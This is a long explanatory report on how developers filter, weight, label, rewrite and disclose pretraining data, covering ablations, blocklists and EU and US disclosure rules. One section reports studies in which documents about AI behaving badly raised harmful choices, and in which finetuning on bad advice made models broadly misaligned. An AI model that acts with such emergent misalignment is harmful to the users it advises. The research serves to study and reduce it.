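A second experiment gives a better comparison. De la Rosa and colleagues trained the weaker model for another 10,000 steps on different kinds of publishers' text. Newspapers raised its score by 6.4%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4%. Some of the newspaper gain may come from the extra training, but the fiction model had the same amount. Norwegian probably has fewer other sites that can make up for a missing newspaper. When the researchers started from Mistral 7B, which was already trained mostly on English, the publishers' text made very little difference.

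*PashtoCorp* (2026) describes a much smaller test in Pashto, with 400 training steps. Removing news radio, which supplied 35.6% of the documents, lowered the score for recognising names to 13.0%. The paper reports that perplexity improved slightly, to 6.20, but elsewhere it gives a better figure, 6.06, as the baseline for removing a different source. The test is too short and its figures too unclear to guide a decision about news.

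No published ablation from 2025 or 2026 appears to remove outlets with low reliability ratings. Tian and Rizoiu showed that false documents can change a model, but they added text written to teach particular errors. Nobody has measured whether excluding a low-rated outlet harms a model more by removing accurate articles than it helps by removing false claims.

### Removing text about dangerous AI

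Tice and colleagues tested a keyword blocklist that, like C4's word list, filters individual pages rather than whole sites. They wanted to know whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about AI systems that deceive or harm people.

To build the list, the researchers labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed AI or other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. They added terms until the list caught all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data. The final version removed 9.30% of the main pretraining text, about 46 billion tokens, and 7.88% of a smaller dataset for the last stage of pretraining. Because they built the list to catch those 230 documents, its perfect score on them does not measure how many similar documents it would miss elsewhere.

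Some terms were enough on their own to remove a page, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "transformer", which can mean a type of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment. Otherwise, a page was removed only if it contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word. The negative words included "goals", so a report on a robot football tournament could be removed.

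The list caught a lot of unrelated text, mostly about science, software, biology, ecology, the military and government. One removed document was a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a course on professional networking. Tice and colleagues accepted these mistakes so that few relevant pages would get through, and they advise against using the list for a production model.

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, repeating text from the remaining pages to replace what the filter removed. They trained two more models on unfiltered data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful choice. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the article-based questions but not those in the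 textbook-based ones.

| Training data | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for the acceptable choice. Filtering strengthened that preference and barely reduced general ability. After finetuning, the model averaged 48% on seven benchmarks with the filter and 49% without it. But adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones.

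The experiment doesn't show which removed text caused the improvement. The filtered model was trained on fewer stories about harmful AI, but also on less text about machine learning, ecology and the military, and it saw some other pages more often. A control model trained without a random 9.3% of the data would have helped. Each condition was also run only once, and the published error bars cover different wordings of the questions, not different seeds. A difference of 14 to 18 points is probably too large to be chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% is harder to judge.

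### How finetuning changes the comparison

Finetuning can reverse which of two models makes more harmful choices. Tice and colleagues' model trained with extra documents on badly behaved AI made more harmful choices than the unfiltered model before finetuning, but fewer after both were finetuned identically. The model trained with good examples kept its advantage after finetuning. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, it made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the filter to the good examples had improved results slightly further before finetuning, but this extra improvement largely disappeared afterwards.

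In the Norwegian study, finetuning on nearly 5,000 instructions narrowed the gap between the models trained with and without publishers' text. Longpre and colleagues found that finetuning does not always close such gaps. When they finetuned models on text from various years, each year between the pretraining data and the test still lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average, even if the finetuning data came from the same year as the test.

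Later training can also bring back behaviour that filtering had reduced. Tice and colleagues finetuned their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. All four models became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on filtered data.

A developer should therefore test both models before finetuning, then finetune them identically and test again. The first comparison shows how the exclusion changed the pretrained model, and the second shows which differences users would notice. Developers who release a model's weights also need to test the models after the kinds of further finetuning that users are likely to do.

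### Keeping harmful text

A model trained without abusive text may be bad at recognising or avoiding abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models of about 1 billion parameters on C4 mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. They used two seeds for each mixture, then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one set of prompts.

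| Method applied after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Li and colleagues think it worked better with 4chan text because the model had learned toxicity as a more distinct concept. They measure how far a concept i overlaps with others as

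E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

where each v is the direction, of length 1, that represents a concept inside the model. If toxicity shares its direction with medical vocabulary, E is close to 1, and steering away from toxicity also damages the model's medical writing. In a tiny artificial model, E fell for a rare concept as the researchers added more examples of it. They did not measure E in the larger models, but simple classifiers could detect toxicity somewhat more accurately from the activations of a model trained with 4chan text.

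This is fairly good evidence for keeping some abusive text in the training data of small models, provided that the developer suppresses the toxic behaviour afterwards. Without that step, the 4chan model was more toxic, which matters for anyone who releases a model straight from pretraining. The study doesn't show that including false news would have the same benefit. The curator still has to decide which harmful text is instructive and which behaviour to suppress.

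Developers still remove some harmful text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection filtered out personal information and sexual and similar content, and plans to add filters for individual harms. The case for removing personal information such as a home address does not depend on how the removal affects benchmark scores.

### Lowering a source's weight

A developer can train on a source less often instead of removing it. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the right amount may lie between none and all. Toxicity after steering fell as the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 10%. Above 10% it rose again, but stayed below the level of the model trained without 4chan text. The amount of C4 text was kept constant, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more tokens, up to 25.7 billion instead of 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues do not suggest that 10% is right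 for other models.

Nobody seems to have run a similar series with unreliable news outlets. A developer could train models with these outlets at 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of their normal weight and see at what weight false beliefs start to increase.

Weighting replaces a yes-or-no judgment with a number for every source, and the number is just as easy to leave unexplained. A low weight can also amount to removal for a small site. At a weight of 0.1, a newspaper with 50,000 articles still contributes about 5,000, but a village site with 20 pages contributes about two.

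### Telling the model where a page comes from

Readers judge a claim partly by who makes it, but pretraining usually gives a model the text without the source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the hostname, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the start of each page. The model used the hostname as context but did not have to predict it. They left the hostnames out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them.

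A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also reports that including full URLs sped up training, but that labelling pages with quality scores or topics had no noticeable benefit.

The addresses also let users influence the answers. On a test of common sense, Gao and colleagues' model scored 54.7 with no address before the question, 53.6 with 4chan's address and 60.9 with a trivia site's. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model less likely to produce toxic text. Made-up addresses also worked if they suggested the right kind of site.

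The method appeals to curators because nobody has to rate the sources. It still worked when the addresses were replaced with meaningless codes, so the main benefit seems to come from showing the model which pages belong together. But somebody still has to choose between domain, hostname and full URL, as with a blocklist, and decide which address, if any, to put before a user's question. A company that always used Wikipedia's address would be choosing whose style and assumptions the model follows.

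Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse at working out what kind of text they were reading from a short prompt.

None of these results shows that a model with labels would favour a newspaper's claims over a propaganda site's. *The SMeL Test* (2025) could help test this. It gives a model documents on one topic from sources of different reliability, each with an address, and penalises the model if an untrustworthy source influences its summary. A developer could run it on two models that differ only in whether their training data included addresses.

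### Rewriting pages

Rewriting a page keeps its information but changes the presentation. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a pipeline that scores FineWeb-Edu pages for safety and uses the model Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite unsafe ones so that they explain the risks and add context to misleading statements. The pipeline produced more than 100 billion tokens. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes two related methods. One turns the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. The other inserts a special marker at random points in harmful text so that the model learns to associate the marker with harm and developers can use the marker to steer the finished model.

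The output shows that rewriting is practical at scale, but not that the rewritten pages are accurate. A small model may introduce errors or soften a legitimate accusation. Rewriting also removes the author's voice. Suppose a former prisoner's angry essay describes beatings by guards. If the rewriter adds that such claims may be exaggerated, the essay stays in the corpus but no longer makes the same case. The curator has to decide what context is fair and write that decision into a prompt, which the model then applies to millions of pages.

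Somebody also has to choose which pages need rewriting, and classifiers often confuse reporting harm with promoting it. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They found that 2.1–4.1% of pages in web corpora promoted harm, while 3.4–10.6% discussed it neutrally. When their classifier flagged a page for harmful sexual content, it was correct 92% of the time. For hate and violence, it was correct only 59% of the time and found only 44% of the harmful pages. The test set had an unusually large share of harmful pages, so a smaller share of the flags would be correct on an ordinary crawl. Most of the harmless pages the classifier flagged were reports of hateful or violent incidents, like those on a news site.

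## Recording and publishing the choices

An outsider can judge a blocklist only if the developer records how it was used. The list's name isn't enough. Prigent updates UT1 two or three times a week, so "filtered with UT1" could refer to any of more than a hundred versions a year. The cited name also omits which categories and matching unit the developer chose.

### What a record should contain

The record below is an invented example in which a developer has applied a blocklist to a crawl of 1 billion pages and 800 billion tokens. For each line, the last column gives the judgment that readers can see and dispute.

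| Line | Invented entry | Judgment it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and purpose | Safe Classroom list, made for school networks | That a standard for children suits a model for adults |
| Version | Copy of 3 March 2026, used on crawls from 2019 to 2025 | That a site's status in 2026 applies to its older pages |
| Categories | Used: adult, phishing, gambling, misleading news. Dropped: dating, drugs, sex education | What counts as harmful |
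| Matching unit | Registered domain, but hostname on 40 blogging platforms | When one writer's page may remove a neighbour's |
| Hand corrections | Staff checked the 500 largest of 42,000 matched domains and restored 61. A random sample of 300 others had 9 errors, which staff corrected | Which mistakes are worth finding |
| Total removed | 8 million pages (0.8%), 9.6 billion tokens (1.2%) | How much loss is acceptable |
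| Largest by pages | filedump.example: 900,000 pages, 90 million tokens | Whether a whole platform should go |
| Largest by tokens | dailyvoice.example: 400,000 pages, 480 million tokens | Whether a whole newspaper should go |
| Removal rates | English 0.7%, Welsh 6%; Western Europe 0.6%, West Africa 1.9% | Which groups may bear a larger loss |
| Reasons | Phishing: protects users. Adult: unsuitable for the product. Gambling: mostly spam. Misleading news: scored below 60 by an outside rater on 3 March 2026 | Whether each reason fits the sites it removes |
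| Objections | Web form, answer within 30 days, corrections apply to the next corpus | Who bears the cost of a mistake until then |

The record should rank the removed domains by both pages and tokens, because the two rankings differ. A file host accounts for the most removed pages, at about 100 tokens each, but a newspaper accounts for the most removed tokens, with 5% of all the removed text.

The random sample gives an estimate of how many mistakes the developer left in place. An error rate of 3% among the 41,500 smaller domains comes to about 1,250 sites, although with a sample of 300 the true number could be anywhere from roughly 600 to 2,300. A reader with the same ratings could also test the news cut-off by lowering it to 40 and seeing which outlets return, which would be impossible if the developer had published only the label "unreliable news".

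Counting removals by language is cheap while the filter is running and expensive afterwards.

RefinedWeb's documentation covers perhaps half of these lines, but it gives no reason for each category and no way for site owners to object.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is openly released. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

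A provider has to name domains on the form only for sites that it, or someone working for it, crawled. A large provider has to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content it took from them and used in training. A small or medium-sized company has to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A provider that trains only on Common Crawl names the archive and lists no domains.

Suppose a large developer trains on pages from 1 million domains that it crawled itself and has to name 100,000 of them. If a village newspaper is missing from the list, a reader cannot tell whether it is on a blocklist or is one of the 900,000 smaller sites that the model did train on. The absence of a national newspaper would be more informative, but it still wouldn't show whether the developer blocked the site, a classifier rejected its pages or the publisher opted out.

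The cut-off is also ambiguous. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty over whether the 10% applies to each type of content or to all content together, and over how to measure size. If a developer ranked all content by storage space, video sites could push most text sites off the list. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the advocacy group Open Future describes the clearer rule it had proposed, a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of content. The weights would also have shown how much each site contributed.

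The form requires much less detail about filtering. A provider must describe in general terms how it removes content that is illegal under EU law. The instructions give "blacklists, keywords, and model-based classifiers" as examples, but exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". This part of the form therefore doesn't cover quality classifiers. It probably doesn't cover cut-offs based on news ratings either, because unreliable articles are usually legal. The form comes closest to covering quality filters in its part on public datasets, where a provider that used only part of a large dataset must indicate its "general approach to selecting those parts".

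This is an odd gap, since one of the European Commission's stated aims is to help companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data. They can't do this well if they know only the sources and not how the provider selected data from them. The Commission says it had to protect trade secrets, including exactly how providers curate their data.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it does not check whether particular content was used in training.

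The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including developers that had not published a summary. The Commission is also reviewing whether copyright holders have enough information about training data and may propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). Copyright holders mainly want to know what developers kept, so the review is unlikely to lead to a rule requiring developers to list what they removed.

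### California and US federal purchasing

The California Legislature (2024) passed AB 2013, which covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers had to post documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026, and must do so again for each later release. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists exemptions for systems used in security, aircraft operation and national defence.

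The California law goes further than the EU form on filtering in one respect. Developers must disclose any cleaning, processing or other modification of their datasets and the purpose of each, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin (2025). That should cover blocklists as well as quality classifiers. But the law requires only a high-level summary, so a developer could probably comply by writing that it filtered web pages "to improve quality and safety". The essay *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticizes the law for requiring precision about minor details, such as the date a dataset was first used, but not about how developers filter dangerous material.

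US federal purchasing rules focus on a model's answers. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can show compliance by providing documents such as evaluations, specifications and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question). The order tells officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. In December 2025, guidance from the White House budget office added model cards, which are short documents about a model's training and limits, and a way for users to report bad answers. Neither the order nor the guidance requires vendors to list the websites they excluded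 from training data.

The rules could still matter for a blocklist. Suppose a vendor removed every outlet that NewsGuard scores below 60, including Newsmax and the Daily Wire. An official might call that a partisan judgment. The vendor could answer that the order concerns outputs, and could present test results showing balanced answers. Publishing the cut-off would help the vendor argue that it had hidden nothing, but it would also give the official something to object to. A vendor that expects publication to hurt more than it helps has a reason not to disclose the cut-off.

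### What developers have published

Large developers were slow to publish the EU summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for them in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Several summaries came out shortly before enforcement began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), for example, is dated 30 July, three days before. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the Dublin research group AI Accountability Lab, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but have none.

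None of the summaries found by early August named the websites that a provider had crawled, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most providers that used Common Crawl also didn't say which snapshots they used. Without knowing the snapshots, nobody can reconstruct the set of pages the filters started from or calculate a removal rate.

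Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists types of site in the space for domain names: technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites. It adds that the sites include .com, .org and .net addresses, which gives a reader almost no information. Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" as its measures for illegal content but doesn't describe any of them.

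OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also gives types of site instead of names, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". But it does identify one outside list, the US Trade Representative's list of "notorious markets" for counterfeiting and piracy. OpenAI uses this list as a "signal" when deciding which sites to exclude, which leaves it unclear whether it removes every listed site. The list is public, so readers can look up the sites on it. Like UT1, it was made for another purpose, trade policy, although a list of piracy sites suits a copyright filter well. The summary also mentions filtering for quality and safety several times without naming a classifier, threshold or category.

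These two summaries therefore don't list what the developer removed or name what it kept from its own crawl. The size figures don't help much either. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the form's broad bands often group very different models together. The top band for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a filter could remove half of a 40-trillion-token corpus and the developer would still tick the same box.

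Grades for these summaries measure how well a provider answered the Commission's questions, so a summary with little detail can still score highly. Blankvoort and colleagues split the form into 242 small checks, gave each 0, 0.5 or 1, and weighted the checks by importance. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) applies the method to Anthropic's summary, which scored 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. But the section on data processing, which includes the line about "blocking", scored 90% for transparency because the Commission asked for only a general description. Similarly, Bria AI scored 87% in the January assessment with a model trained only on licensed data, for which the form requires few details.

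### Open and closed pipelines

The best grades mostly go to open projects, such as those of the French company Pleias and the Swiss developers of Apertus. But a summary is the least important thing an open project can offer. If the developer also releases its code, blocklists and finished corpus, outsiders can rerun the filter and count what it removes.

Most of the measurements of removed and remaining text in earlier sections depended on this. Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 and Abadji and colleagues' audit of UT1 both needed access to the pages a filter had removed or labelled. With closed models, researchers have had to infer the filtering, either by rebuilding GPT-3's filter from its published description or by testing which official phrases a commercial model could complete. Neither method can produce a list of the sites a company blocked.

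Open projects can still keep poor records, though. Readers could notice the inconsistent figures in *FLUX* because they were public, but could not correct them without more data. Open projects also leave out the reasons for their choices, so a script shows which categories the developer loaded but not why.

Cost is a weak reason for closed developers not to publish their choices. Volunteers and small research groups have filled in the EU form, and Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that well-funded companies should be able to as well. A removal record would take more work than the form, but most of its numbers are counts that a pipeline can save as it runs.

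### Would spammers and propagandists adapt?

A spammer who finds their domain on a published blocklist can move the same text to a new one for about $10 a year. At that price, the Pravda network could replace 200 sites for about $2,000 a year.

Secrecy offers only limited protection against this, however. UT1 is already public, and researchers publish reports on the Pravda network, so the network's operators can guess that careful developers block its known sites. A developer can also wait until training is finished before publishing. Operators who then move to new domains can affect only later corpora, which need a fresh list anyway.

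The objection is stronger for classifiers and word rules. A spammer with a copy of a classifier can keep rewriting a page until it passes. A developer could reasonably keep an anti-spam classifier private and publish its removal rates by language, region and topic. Some addresses should also stay private, especially those of sites with child abuse material, because a public list would help people find them.

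### Would lawsuits follow?

The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that mandatory disclosure of sources may expose providers to legal claims. The Commission partly intends this, since it wants copyright holders to be able to enforce their rights. Copyright holders still have to prove in court that a developer used their work.

The legal risk comes mostly from lists of the sites a developer kept. A list of removed sites shows at most that the developer downloaded their pages. That could matter in some courts, but the list can also help the developer's defence. OpenAI's statement about piracy sites is useful to OpenAI for that reason.

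A newspaper removed under the label "fake news" may sue the developer for defamation. The developer can reduce that risk by recording the fact behind the decision, such as a score from a named rater on a given date, instead of a verdict on the newspaper. The score is also more useful to readers because they can check it.

### Would every entry become a fight?

Political groups, companies and governments would contest entries on a published list. NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC shows how serious such disputes can become, and a developer with a public list of excluded outlets would be an easy target. Keeping the list private wouldn't remove the pressure. An official or an advertiser who learned of it could demand changes, and the developer could agree without anyone else knowing.

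The number of complaints might be manageable. If one in 10,000 of RefinedWeb's 4.57 million entries led to a complaint, the developer would have about 460 to answer. At an hour each, that is under three months' work for one person. Most owners of phishing sites are unlikely to complain. The harder problem is that organised groups complain more than small sites do, so a developer that corrected only contested entries would gradually bias the list in favour of groups with lawyers. Also checking a random sample of entries would find some of the wrongly blocked village newspapers and clinics that never complain.

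### Is the list a trade secret?

This objection is weak for the names of crawled sites. Any large developer can crawl the same public web, so a competitor would probably gain little from seeing a list of the biggest domains.

The objection is stronger for selection. Mizrahi and colleagues found that equally good filters can choose very different pages, and a company may have spent heavily on finding a good one. But a competitor would learn little from the reason for excluding dating sites or from the removal rate for Welsh text. A developer can publish both and keep the classifier secret.

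### Access for auditors and site owners

A developer that won't publish its list could show it to independent auditors. China's source rule gives assessors access to sampling records, although the rule applies the state's criteria. An auditor could draw 300 removed domains at random and check each by hand. If none had been removed by mistake, the true error rate would probably be below 1%.

The developer could also publish a hash of the list when it releases the model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one entry changes the code. An auditor given the list a year later could then confirm that it was the original, while nobody could read the entries from the code.

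Auditor access requires the public to trust an auditor whom the developer may have chosen and paid. A small audit team is also unlikely to include people who can judge sites in Slovak or Pashto, and site owners still don't know that their sites are on the list.

A lookup service would solve the owner's problem without publishing everything. The owner would prove control of a domain, for example by placing a file on the site, and receive the category, date and reason for any entry. For domains that a provider doesn't list, the Commission already suggests that copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest should be able to ask whether the provider used their content for training. This is voluntary, and an owner who was told "no" wouldn't know whether a blocklist, a classifier or the crawler was responsible. If the answer had to include the reason, the publisher of Têtu could have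 learned that a French university's list classed the magazine as pornography, and asked for a correction before the next model was trained.
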